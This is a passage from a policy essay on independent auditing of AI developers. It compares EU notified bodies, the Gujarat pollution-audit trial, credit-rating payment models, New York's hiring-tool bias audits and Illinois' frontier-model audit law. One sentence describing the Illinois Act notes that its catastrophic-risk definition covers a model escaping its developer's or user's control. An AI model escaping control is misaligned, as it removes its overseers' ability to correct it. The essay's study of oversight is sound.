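The gap between the columns overstates the queue, since applications include refusals, withdrawals and requests to change a certificate, and one application can lead to several certificates. Waiting times are a better guide. In the Commission's survey release of August 2025, 60 per cent of notified bodies took 13 to 18 months to certify a quality system and product together, and another 29 per cent took 19 to 24 months, according to IPN's *New EC survey reveals slow progress in MDR and IVDR certifications*.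 Part of the delay came from manufacturers, who held the file for 58 per cent of that time on average. The most common reason for refusing an application was that it was incomplete.

In 2023 the EU responded by extending the deadlines for devices certified under the old directives. These devices were supposed to meet the new rules by May 2024, but higher-risk ones now have until the end of 2027 and the rest until the end of 2028, provided that their makers applied in time. Some implants can therefore stay on sale under the old certificates until 17 years after the PIP fraud came out.

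More than half of EU device companies have cut their product ranges to cope with the new rules, according to a study for the Commission described in RAPS's *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates*. It is hard to tell how much patients lost, because some of those products may have been old, been unprofitable or lacked good evidence of safety.

In May 2026 the Commission set time limits for the assessments themselves (Eglovitch, 2026, *European Commission publishes implementing regulation on conformity assessments by notified bodies*). The limits will not apply to contracts signed before 25 February 2027, and notified bodies doubt they will have the staff to meet them, according to Morgan Lewis' *Recent EU and UK Medical Devices Developments* (2026). The limits could shorten the wait, but a short-staffed certifier could also meet them by checking less.

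### Which AI systems need an outside assessor

The AI Act adopts this model for some of the AI systems it classes as high-risk. Providers, the companies that build the systems, can assess many of them themselves, according to *Article 43*, a page in the European Commission's online guide to the Act. The starting dates below come from the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July.

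| High-risk system | Who assesses it | Rules start |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems, such as remote face recognition | The provider, if it has fully applied official European standards; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Other listed uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and education | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| AI that is, or is a safety component of, a regulated product such as a medical device | A notified body, where the product's own law calls for one | 2 August 2028 |

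Every provider of a biometric system will need an outside assessment if, by the starting date, European standards organisations have not finished the standards and the Commission has not issued its own specifications instead. The standards are already late, which is one reason legislators gave for postponing that date. Notified bodies will do these assessments, except where police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, in which case a public authority will.

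A company can sell a hiring system that no outsider has checked. The Commission may extend outside assessment to hiring and the other listed uses, but it must first consider how well self-assessment works and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. A shortage of assessors could therefore become a reason not to require outside assessment.

Providers need a new assessment after any substantial modification, unless they planned the change and described it in the documentation for the original assessment. This rule suits a scanner whose software changes once a year better than a system whose underlying model is replaced every few months. Notified bodies do not certify general-purpose models, since the Act covers those in a separate chapter. There, a code of practice provides for outside evaluators.

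### Few assessors and a later start

Under *Article 35* of the AI Act, the European Commission must keep a public list of designated bodies. The July amendment gives no count of them, but it cites member states' delays in setting up the authorities that designate assessors as one reason for its new dates. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, a study of those authorities, found that most member states were behind schedule a week before the August 2025 deadline. That October, Team-NB warned that a shortage of bodies able to review AI could seriously hinder the Act (Taylor 2025, *Notified bodies highlight issue that could ‘massively hinder’ AI regulation*). Team-NB's members would gain from quicker designation, but the device reform had shown that the risk was real.

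The amendment is meant to speed up designation. Bodies can submit a single application for AI and product approval where the product law allows it. Authorities will designate them by the kind of AI they can assess, with separate codes for, for example, systems that handle images and generative AI. This is similar to the separate tracks that Groves and colleagues recommended for individual assurers.

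Existing product certifiers can also assess AI in the products they certify if an authority has already checked their independence and competence, but they must apply for an AI designation by 28 January 2028. BSI (2026), itself a certifier, pointed out that authorities had vetted device certifiers for their knowledge of devices, not of AI. New York similarly excused experienced accountants from its examination in 1896, but they had already been practising accountancy.

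The rules for biometrics and other listed uses now start 16 months later than planned, and those for AI in products start a year later. The delay gives authorities more time to designate assessors, but it also postpones the income that would pay for them. A firm that hired machine-learning specialists for August 2026 has to pay them for longer before it gets any clients from the new rules.

Other parts of the amendment are likely to reduce demand permanently:

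- Machinery moves out of the AI Act's main regime and will get its AI requirements through its own regulation.
- AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger people or property.
- Makers who may rely on harmonised standards instead of a notified body keep that choice when they add AI to a product.

The Act also exempts most systems already on the market when the rules start, until the provider significantly changes their design. This gives providers a reason to launch early, which should shorten the initial queue for assessments but leave more systems unassessed.

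### Independence from the provider

The European Commission's *Article 31* requires a notified body to be independent of the provider, of the provider's competitors and of anyone else with an economic interest in the system. Neither the body nor its assessors may help design, develop, market or use high-risk AI systems, although the body may use an assessed system it needs for its own operations. They may not do consultancy that could compromise their judgement. The wording does not limit this ban to work for their own clients, whereas the Sarbanes-Oxley ban on consulting covers only an auditor's own clients. The body must carry liability insurance unless the state accepts the liability, and must employ enough experts to judge any work it gives to subcontractors.

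These rules would have stopped a firm from being paid to advise on deals it then audited, as Andersen was at Enron. But Article 31 does not limit the share of a notified body's income that may come from one provider, and it has no equivalent of the three-year rule for lead device auditors. In the ordinary procedure, the provider still chooses and pays the body.

Under the July amendment, the Commission will choose the notified body for some AI systems, but the provider will pay it directly. The Commission's AI Office will oversee most high-risk systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and those that form part of a very large online platform. If such a system needs an outside assessment, the Commission will assign the work to a notified body and may take it away immediately if the body does it badly. This will apply to few systems, mainly biometric ones, because the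 AI Office's powers over a company's own-model systems exclude AI in regulated products. A notified body that wants more of this work will have to satisfy the Commission, and a provider that dislikes its findings cannot replace it.

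## Who picks and pays the auditor: a field experiment and the credit raters

In most markets, companies choose and pay the firms that examine them. The European Commission's power to pick the notified body for a few AI systems is a rare exception, and Sarbanes-Oxley only moved the choice from a company's executives to its audit committee. A trial with Indian factories and the history of credit ratings provide evidence of how much this arrangement biases findings.

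### What a false finding is worth

Suppose an examiner has five clients who each pay $100,000 a year, and discovers that one of them has broken a rule. If the examiner reports it, the client will hire someone more agreeable next year. If the examiner signs a clean report instead, the client stays, but somebody may find out and put the examiner out of business. If p is the chance of being found out, a false report pays when

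p × $500,000 < $100,000,

that is, whenever p is below 20 per cent. If an honest report would also scare off one other client, the examiner has $200,000 to lose and the threshold rises to 40 per cent. Skipping the tests saves money too, which makes a false report more tempting still.

An examiner with 20 clients paying $100,000 each would be risking $2 million to keep one fee, so a 5 per cent chance of discovery would be enough to keep the report honest. With two clients, the chance would have to be 50 per cent. Few companies build frontier models, so an auditor who specialises in them will have few clients and a lot to lose by offending one. Having many clients does not fully protect against this, as Andersen showed at Enron, because a partner whose career depends on one account can have more to lose from honesty than the firm does.

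If a regulator assigns examiners at random and clients cannot replace them, an honest report no longer costs the examiner anything, so even a small chance of discovery deters false reports. The client could still offer a bribe, but it would have to exceed p × $500,000. That is only $5,000 if the chance of discovery is 1 per cent, and $100,000 if it is 20 per cent.

Re-checks raise that chance. If each audit has an independent one-in-five chance of being repeated by a second examiner who always spots false reports, an examiner who falsifies one report has a 20 per cent chance of being caught. An examiner who falsifies five has a 67 per cent chance (1 − 0.8⁵).

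When a common pool pays every examiner the same fee, clients also cannot withhold money until they like the report, and careless examiners cannot undercut careful ones. But the fee has to cover the work. If an honest audit costs $80,000 and the pool pays $50,000, examiners will be tempted to make up the results.

### The old audits in Gujarat

In 1995 farmers in the Indian state of Gujarat sued the state government for letting factories dump waste into an irrigation canal. The High Court responded by requiring the most polluting plants to have a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollution in the plant's waste water and chimneys, and reported to the state's pollution regulator.

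The court had anticipated conflicts of interest. Audit teams needed technical degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify auditors who filed false reports. A plant that filed no audit risked closure.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports, from interviews conducted before the experiment, that plants could buy an audit report for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300). An honest audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were presumably not taking the measurements at all. The regulator knew the reports were unreliable and barely read them.

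### Four changes at once

Duflo and her colleagues worked with the regulator on a two-year trial covering all 473 plants in two industrial regions that they judged subject to this audit rule. They picked about half at random for a new system and left the others under the old one. The new system differed in four ways:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept it.
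- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees per plant, enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit. Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000 on average.
- Staff from engineering colleges re-measured a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

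To score accuracy, the researchers calculated for each pollutant

gap = (auditor's reading − re-check reading) ÷ standard deviation of the re-checks,

and then averaged the gaps, giving water and air pollution equal weight. A score of zero meant the auditor and the re-checkers agreed.

Near the end of the second year, the same colleges also re-measured a sample of plants under the old system, whose auditors had no reason to expect re-checks. The legal limit for dust from boiler chimneys was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors under the old system reported 7 per cent of plants over the limit, but the re-checks found 59 per cent. The auditors had cheated by reporting readings just under the limit for most plants, so that they would pass without looking suspiciously good. The table gives the share of dust readings between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit.

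| | Auditors' reports | Re-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of readings under the old system falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new system cut that share by about 80 per cent. Auditors still reported far more dust readings just under the limit than the re-checks found, so some false reporting continued.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 active in the second year. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit when it worked under the new system, so the improvement did not come from attracting more honest firms. In Gujarat, the same firms reported more or less honestly depending on who chose and paid them and whether anyone checked their work, whereas Colonel Carter had told senators in 1933 that conscience restrained accountants.

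### Less pollution, mostly from the worst plants

The plants under the new system also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found pollution 0.21 standard deviations lower at these plants than at the others. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the gap. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme 1 per cent of readings, the difference fell to 0.11 but remained statistically significant.

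The improvement was mainly in water pollution. In *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, J-PAL, the research network to which the economists belong, reports a 28 per cent cut in air and water pollution combined, but the fall in air pollution alone was too small to distinguish from chance.

Nearly all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose, because plants cleaned up where an honest report could get them closed. The regulator threatened closure or ordered the power cut off in more than 70 per cent of cases where a plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but in fewer than 10 per cent where the excess was under half the limit. An honest audit of an AI developer would similarly change little if no one could act on a bad result.

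Duflo and colleagues roughly estimated that the new system cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, though they described the figures as far from definitive.

### Which change did the work

The experiment can't separate the effects of the new system's parts, because every plant under that system got all of them. The sample was too small to test each part separately. Duflo and colleagues also doubted that the parts would work alone. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still help an auditor win clients, even with re-checks. If nobody re-checked the readings, an auditor could take a higher fee and still invent them.

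Some evidence bears on two parts of the new system, the accuracy bonus and the re-checks. Reported pollution at plants under the new system fell steadily during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second, just as auditors' pay began to depend on accuracy. Auditors had probably become more truthful, since the plants had not suddenly become dirtier. This evidence is weaker than the main result because the researchers did not choose at random which auditors got the bonus, and something else could have changed that month. The re-checks also seem to have mattered. When one of an auditor's clients under the old system had recently been re-checked, the auditor became more accurate with their other clients in that system.

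More money alone probably does not explain the improvement. If it did, firms would have done better work for all their clients, but those that worked under both systems improved only under the new one.

### Gujarat kept the cheaper parts

The regulator's leaders approved the changes in 2012, but the High Court had made the audit rule and did not agree until 2015. Since then, software has assigned auditors at random and plants have paid a fixed fee. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from a funder of the trial, reports that on-site re-checking had still not begun four years later. Officials read the audit reports themselves instead. They gave no reason for not re-checking on site, though 3ie suggested that money, staff or the influence of existing auditors might explain it.

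The partial version may still be much better than the old one, but the trial gives no estimate of its effect. In the five-client example, removing the re-checks makes a bribe cheap again.

Other Indian states studied the model but did not adopt it. Odisha and Andhra Pradesh had no existing auditors to assign and continued to let factories certify themselves.

In August 2025 India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules for environmental auditors. Auditors will qualify by examination or, for a limited period, by experience. One rule calls for random assignment, but others mention audits that the project's owner assigns. Auditors have a right to enter a site and take samples only for work that a government body assigns. *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, an article by lawyers in Law and Other Things, argued that gaps in authority and transparency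 could undermine the auditors' credibility. The ministry left audit fees to later guidelines, and if those let owners negotiate fees, random assignment will lose some of its value.

### When bond issuers began to pay

Credit rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. Investors once paid for the grades through subscriptions. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issue the bonds, and S&P followed in July 1974.

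*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) used the four-year gap to see how the change affected ratings, comparing the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. A general improvement in bonds can't explain this, because it would have raised both agencies' ratings.

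S&P's ratings rose by about a fifth of a category on average, which saved a typical issuer about $51,000 a year in interest at 1974 prices. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds with a greater conflict of interest, where the issuer probably paid a higher fee or had more to gain from a better rating.

A higher rating may still be accurate, because an issuer that hires an agency may show it private information that justifies a better grade. Some evidence supports this, as agencies that charged issuers became better at predicting defaults after the switch, relative to agencies that investors paid. S&P could have both learned more about its clients and judged them more leniently.

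Researchers have also found signs of bias in later ratings. Treasury & Risk's *big spenders rank higher* (2011) describes a study of 30 years of Moody's data. No A-rated governments defaulted, compared with 1.8 per cent of A-rated companies and 27.2 per cent of A-rated securities backed by mortgages and other loans. The countries and cities that Moody's rated most harshly paid it about half as much as issuers of less creditworthy debt. This is consistent with a bias towards issuers that paid more, but mortgage securities were also newer and harder to assess, so part of the gap may be honest error.

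The bias can be harder to see when ratings are private. According to a press article in a submission to ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator, American insurance regulators compared confidential ratings of insurers' loans with their own valuation office's scores and found that smaller agencies' ratings were notably higher on average. Kroll, one of the smaller agencies, called the research "statistically unsound" and accused its larger rival Fitch of promoting it to win business. AI model testers also commonly work under confidential contracts, which make this kind of comparison difficult for anyone but a regulator.

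### Would it help if investors paid?

Having investors pay for ratings still leaves the rater with a conflict of interest, because an investor who already owns a bond wants a high rating and one who is about to buy wants a low one. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes an experiment in which participants' ratings leaned towards their client's position, though less so when the rated company had sophisticated investors who might notice.

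Investor-paid ratings don't seem to be reliably better either. Qin and Zhou, in *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, compared Egan-Jones, an agency that investors pay, with three that charge issuers. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was more lenient and no more accurate. Differences between agencies with the same payment model mattered as much as the model itself.

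Bond buyers have some protection because they can demand more interest when they distrust a rating. Badoer, Demiroglu and James found in *Ratings Quality and Borrowing Choice* that investors do so when an issuer-paid rating is more favorable than an investor-paid one. People affected by an AI system can seldom make such a comparison, since most of them will never see a report on it.

### The reform Congress left to the SEC

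After the financial crisis, Senator Al Franken proposed that a public body should choose which agency rated each new mortgage security or similar product. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required the SEC to study the idea and put it into effect unless an alternative would be better, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *SEC Report Reveals Doubts About Franken Credit Rating Proposal, Wants More Study* (2012). In December 2012 the SEC's report compared this system with two milder options and recommended holding a roundtable, according to the law firm Orrick.

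One of the SEC's concerns was that an issuer could still hire a more lenient agency in addition to the assigned one. An AI developer could likewise publish a more favorable report alongside the assigned audit, but a regulator could rely on the assigned audit alone.

Dodd-Frank added a requirement that SEC staff examine the rating agencies every year and publish a summary of their findings. The SEC's *Office of Credit Ratings Reports and Studies* lists the latest staff report as April 2026. But Moody's, S&P and Fitch, which do at least 95 per cent of corporate bond ratings according to Penn State, still charge the issuers. The PCAOB's inspections of auditors also left the client paying, and the evidence suggests that they helped. Inspection makes lenient work more likely to be discovered, but a strict firm can still lose the client's fee, so inspections have to be frequent and thorough to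 outweigh the incentive to please a large client.

### Rotation, cooling-off and consulting bans

Legislators have usually chosen safeguards that leave the client in charge of hiring.

Three former chairmen of the SEC told Congress in 2002 that companies should have to change their audit firms regularly, but the Sarbanes-Oxley Act required only the partners to rotate. The Gujarat court had gone further and limited each audit firm to three years with a plant, yet false reports were still common. Rotation limits how much future income an auditor can expect from one client, but the client still chooses the next auditor and can pick a lenient one.

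The case for rotation is stronger if the main problem is familiarity. Max Bazerman and colleagues argued in 1997 that auditors who become deeply involved in a client's interests cannot stay impartial, even if they mean to be honest. The Gujarat audit firms became more truthful when their incentives changed, which suggests that money was the bigger problem there. But they spent only three days a year at each plant. An auditor who works inside an AI developer for months is more likely to adopt its point of view.

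Rotation also loses what an auditor has learned about a developer. If it costs $500,000 to learn how a developer trains, tests and releases its models, that cost is $500,000 a year for an auditor who stays one year and $100,000 a year for one who stays five. For this reason, Duflo and colleagues thought that assignments longer than a year might suit financial audits. A regulator could assign an auditor for several years and forbid the developer to dismiss it.

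Cooling-off periods have less evidence behind them, but the reasoning is similar to that for fees. A job offer from a developer could be worth more to an individual tester than the audit firm's whole fee. Random assignment does not remove this temptation, because testers can still hope to be hired by the developer they are assigned. Making testers wait a year or two before joining a developer they have examined would reduce the temptation. But good researchers may refuse to become auditors if the wait keeps them out of the best-paid jobs in their field, and the few who agree may be those the developers would not have hired.

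The evidence for limiting consulting is better. *Non-rating revenue and conflicts of interest*, a study of Indian rating agencies by Ramin Baghai and Bo Becker, found that agencies gave higher ratings to companies that also bought other services from them. Those companies defaulted more often than their ratings implied. A consulting ban removes the extra fee, but it also stops the people who found a weakness in a model from helping to fix it. Small testing firms would also lose income and might depend more on each audit client.

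India's 2025 rules are narrower and forbid auditors to examine work that they or their firm did. Under such a rule, an AI auditor could advise one developer on its safeguards and audit another. This would be cheaper than the EU's restrictions on notified bodies, but an auditor who hopes to sell advice to a developer later would still have a reason to please that developer.

### Repeating a reading and repeating a judgement

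The re-checks in Gujarat worked because a second team could measure the same chimney with the same equipment, usually within two weeks of the first, and compare the result with a legal limit. A large gap between the two readings was strong evidence that the first team had cheated or been careless.

Some AI audit work can be repeated in the same way. A second auditor can check whether an executive signed the release form before the release date, or run the same automated test many times on the same version of a model and compare the average scores. To allow the test to be rerun, the developer would have to keep a copy of the version the first auditor examined.

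Judgements that a model is too weak to help someone build a weapon, or that a developer's safeguards are adequate, are much harder to re-check. Two careful teams can disagree because they have different skills or made different assumptions, and no legal limit exists to settle the question. A regulator could not tell an honest disagreement from one the developer had paid for. Paying auditors for accuracy could even do harm, because they would earn most by guessing what the re-checkers would conclude, and a team that found a danger everyone else had missed would lose money.

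To check judgements, a regulator would have to inspect how the auditor reached them, as the PCAOB does with audit files. It could also assign two auditors to the most important questions and have each report before seeing the other's answer.

Random assignment needs enough qualified auditors to draw from. Gujarat had 42 active audit firms in the first year of the trial, and more wanted to take part than the researchers needed. If only three organisations can test a frontier model for biological risks, and one has a conflict of interest because a former employee runs the developer's safety team, only two are left to draw from. The fixed fee would also be harder to set. The researchers could work out a fair price from the regulator's list of sampling charges, but no such list exists for AI audits, and a pool that paid too little would bring back the cheap audits that the trial replaced.

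## New York City and Illinois: audits required before there were auditors

New York City and Illinois passed laws requiring AI audits when neither had a recognised group of auditors, whereas Gujarat had dozens of certified audit firms when its regulator began assigning them at random. New York City has enforced its law on hiring software since 2023, so there is evidence of what employers did. The first Illinois audits, of frontier developers, are more than a year away.

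### The New York bias audit

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) bars employers from using an automated tool to screen applicants or candidates for promotion unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice before using the tool.

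The required part of the audit is mostly arithmetic. For a tool that passes or rejects people,

selection rate = people in a group whom the tool passes ÷ people in that group who applied,

impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the highest selection rate of any group.

If a tool passes 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the selection rates are 50 and 30 per cent, and the impact ratio for women is 30 divided by 50, or 0.6. If the tool gives scores instead, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median for all applicants. The auditor calculates ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by the two combined, so Black women, for example, have a separate ratio.

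Federal guidelines on hiring generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group. New York City set no minimum ratio, and according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), guidance from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), the law requires no particular action whatever the audit finds. The employer in the example could publish its 0.6 and keep using the tool, although other laws ban discrimination and a rejected applicant could cite the ratio in a lawsuit.

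The employer might not have to publish its ratio of 0.6, because an auditor may pool data from several employers that use the same tool. Suppose the other employers screened 900 men and 900 women and passed 450 of each. The pooled rates are 50 per cent for men and 48 per cent for women, which gives a ratio of 0.96. The first employer can rely on that figure as long as it gave the auditor its own data, even if the employers were filling different kinds of jobs.

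Another problem is that a few people's scores can greatly change a small group's ratio. One of the city's worked examples has 168 applicants, including 12 Asian women, three of whom (25 per cent) scored above the median. The rate for the top-scoring groups was 75 per cent, so the women's ratio is 0.33. If two more of the women had scored above the median, their ratio would have been 0.56.

The auditor decides whether there is enough data for a "statistically significant" audit, a phrase the department has not defined. If there is too little, the auditor can use test data, for which the department has set no standards either. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules also leave open how the auditor gets access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. In Abbott's terms, a clerk could do the required calculation, but the rules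 leave almost everything that needs expertise to auditors whose expertise nobody has tested.

Under the city's definition of independence, the auditor must be capable of "objective and impartial judgment" and may not have helped develop, distribute or use the tool. During the audit, the auditor may not work for the vendor or for an employer that uses the tool, or have a significant financial interest in either. The city added the explicit bans on employment and financial interests in the second draft of the rules, after public comments on the first. The rules still allow the vendor to choose and pay the auditor. Someone who left the vendor last week could also audit its tool, provided they had never worked on that tool and kept no stake in the company.

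The department does not approve auditors or keep a list of them, and neither the law nor the rules require any qualification.

### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had students check 391 employers for the documents the law requires. Eighteen had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice to applicants. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a separate count of 19 published audits in the law's first six months.

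The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such a tool, and others may have decided that the law did not cover theirs. The department's rules apply only where the employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives the software's score 40 per cent of the weight, an interview 40 per cent and references 20 per cent can reasonably say that it needs no audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies and does not have to tell anyone. Wright and colleagues called the result "null compliance", because an outsider cannot tell whether an employer is ignoring the law or is not covered by it.

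A first violation carries a fine of up to $500, and later ones up to $1,500. Each day of use is a separate violation, so a year of unaudited screening could cost as much as $546,500. But an employer that expects nobody to check has little reason to worry about these fines. It may also prefer the risk of a fine to publishing a ratio that would help someone sue it.

In December 2025 the state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement over the two years to June 2025. According to the comptroller's summary, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, the department struggled to identify violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI. It therefore relied on complaints from applicants who often did not know that software was screening them.

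Filing a complaint was also hard. Three quarters of the comptroller's test calls to the city's helpline went to the wrong place, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). One caller was told to complain to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a vendor's article, reports two real complaints over the two years.

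The review also found problems with published audits. The department had looked at 32 companies with posted audits and found almost nothing wrong, but the comptroller's staff found 17 potential violations at the same companies, involving the quality of the audits, the data and methods, the auditors' independence and the way the results were posted. The city's technology office could have helped the department judge the audits, but the department had hardly used it.

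The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and lacked the resources to do much more than respond to complaints. It fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations and part of another, and promised to review audits more closely. But it declined to look for violators proactively or to investigate all 17 potential violations. Timko and Schmidt work for a firm that sells bias audits and would gain from stricter enforcement, but their account of the department's reply is unflattering to both sides.

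New York's law therefore created some paid work for auditors but did little to improve its quality. Careful auditors had no advantage over careless ones, because the regulator rarely noticed the difference and employers had good reason to prefer the cheaper report.

### Whom the Illinois Act covers

LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records that the Illinois Senate passed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026.

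The Act defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, counting any later fine-tuning. It requires audits only of frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Investment does not count as revenue, so a new laboratory that had raised billions but sold little would not need an audit, however capable its models were.

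The subject of the audit is also narrow. From 1 January 2028 each large developer must publish and follow a framework for managing "catastrophic risk". The Act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The harm must come from the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The definition does not cover a model that screens job applicants unfairly.

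The framework must cover ten topics, including how the developer decides that a model is dangerous, how it protects unreleased models from theft and how it uses outside assessors. The developer chooses its own danger thresholds and safeguards. The auditor checks compliance with the section of the Act that contains the framework requirements. The audit does not cover the duties in other sections to report serious incidents within 72 hours and to protect whistleblowers.

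The same section forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. If a developer announced that its new model could not help anyone build a biological weapon, an auditor checking compliance would arguably have to find out whether that was true. This would require testing the model, or at least closely examining the developer's tests, so the audit could involve more than comparing a framework with company records.

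### What the auditor reports and what the state can see

The auditor's report must include:

- whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the section;
- any material deviations, the explanation for them and recommendations for improvement;
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority;
- the names of the people who did the audit and any conflicts of interest they had;
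- the method and the kinds of information the auditor reviewed;
- the lead auditor's signature certifying the results.

The signature looks like an engineer's seal, but no board in Illinois could stop a careless AI auditor from signing another report.

The developer must give the auditor all the materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer publishes. But it may restrict note-taking and copying, require auditors to read documents on its premises and prevent them from keeping any. These limits are understandable, because stolen details of a model's weaknesses could be dangerous, but they may leave little in the auditor's files to show how it reached its conclusions. The PCAOB's inspectors judge accountants mainly from such files, so a future inspector of AI auditors could have little to review.

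The developer must publish a summary and a copy of the report within 30 days of receiving the report. It may remove anything necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law. It must describe what kind of material it removed and explain why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows.

The Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency get the redacted copy, and the same redactions apply if either asks for access to the report. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) concludes that no state body has an explicit right to the full version. Suppose the auditor finds that a developer released a model without a test its framework required. Suppose also that the developer, citing public safety, redacts the name of the test and the reason for skipping it. State officials would have to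 decide whether the lapse was serious and whether the redaction was justified without seeing the redacted text.

State officials may still be able to obtain the unredacted report. The developer must keep it for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years, and the Attorney General could presumably demand it in a lawsuit. The Act also exempts any full report in the state's possession from public-records requests, so the drafters seem to have expected officials to obtain one sometimes. An auditor who thought a redaction was misleading would be in a harder position, since the developer can impose confidentiality and the Act's whistleblower section protects employees but doesn't mention auditors.

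The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed on 11 May, would have given the state more than the signed Act does. The two texts differ in several ways, mostly because of a second amendment eight days later.

| | Draft of 11 May | Act as signed |
|---|---|---|
| First audits | 2027 | 2028 |
| Auditor's competence | No rule | "Demonstrated competence" |
| Auditor's independence | No rule on financial ties | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other |
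| State's access on request | Full report, except what federal law requires the developer to remove | Report with the developer's redactions |

So the same amendment made the rules on auditors stricter and reduced the state's ability to check their work. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have let the Attorney General see the unredacted report on request, according to LegiPlex.

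### Who may audit in Illinois

The Act requires a competent auditor to have experience "employing or contracting with" people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. An accounting firm could probably qualify by hiring a few specialists or having used some as contractors. The Act sets no minimum number, does not require the experts to work on the audit, and does not specify who decides whether an auditor has demonstrated competence. In practice the developer will decide when it hires the auditor, and the Attorney General could object afterwards.

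The auditor must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". American accountants use "generally accepted auditing standards" to mean the standards for audits of financial statements, which do not cover AI safety frameworks. The wording may still help accountants claim the work, since they are the only candidates who already have standards by that name.

Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in a newspaper column, *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, wrote that accounting firms know how to check an organisation against a stated set of controls but have not yet built AI expertise into their methods. They thought AI testing laboratories had the opposite problem and that many were also ineligible because they have research relationships with the developers. The claim about ineligibility goes further than the Act, which forbids a financial interest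 but does not define one. An unpaid research partnership would not obviously count. A laboratory that depends on a developer's grants might be disqualified, but a court or the Attorney General would have to decide. Malackowski and Malackowski run an AI assurance company, so they would gain from a reading that disqualified the laboratories.

The developer may pay the auditor but may not make the fee depend on the result. This stops a developer from offering a bonus for a clean report, but not from hiring a different auditor the following year, which was the main pressure in the Gujarat factories. The Act has no rotation rule, no cooling-off period for staff who move between auditor and developer, and no limit on how much of its income an auditor may earn from one client.

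A developer that skips the audit, breaks its own framework or misleads the public about it faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For the smallest developer covered, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. The penalties apply to developers, not auditors. Only the Attorney General can seek them, and the Act gives members of the public no right to sue. The Securities Act of 1933 made accountants liable to investors, but Illinois requires the audit without making auditors similarly liable.

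### Mandate first or profession first

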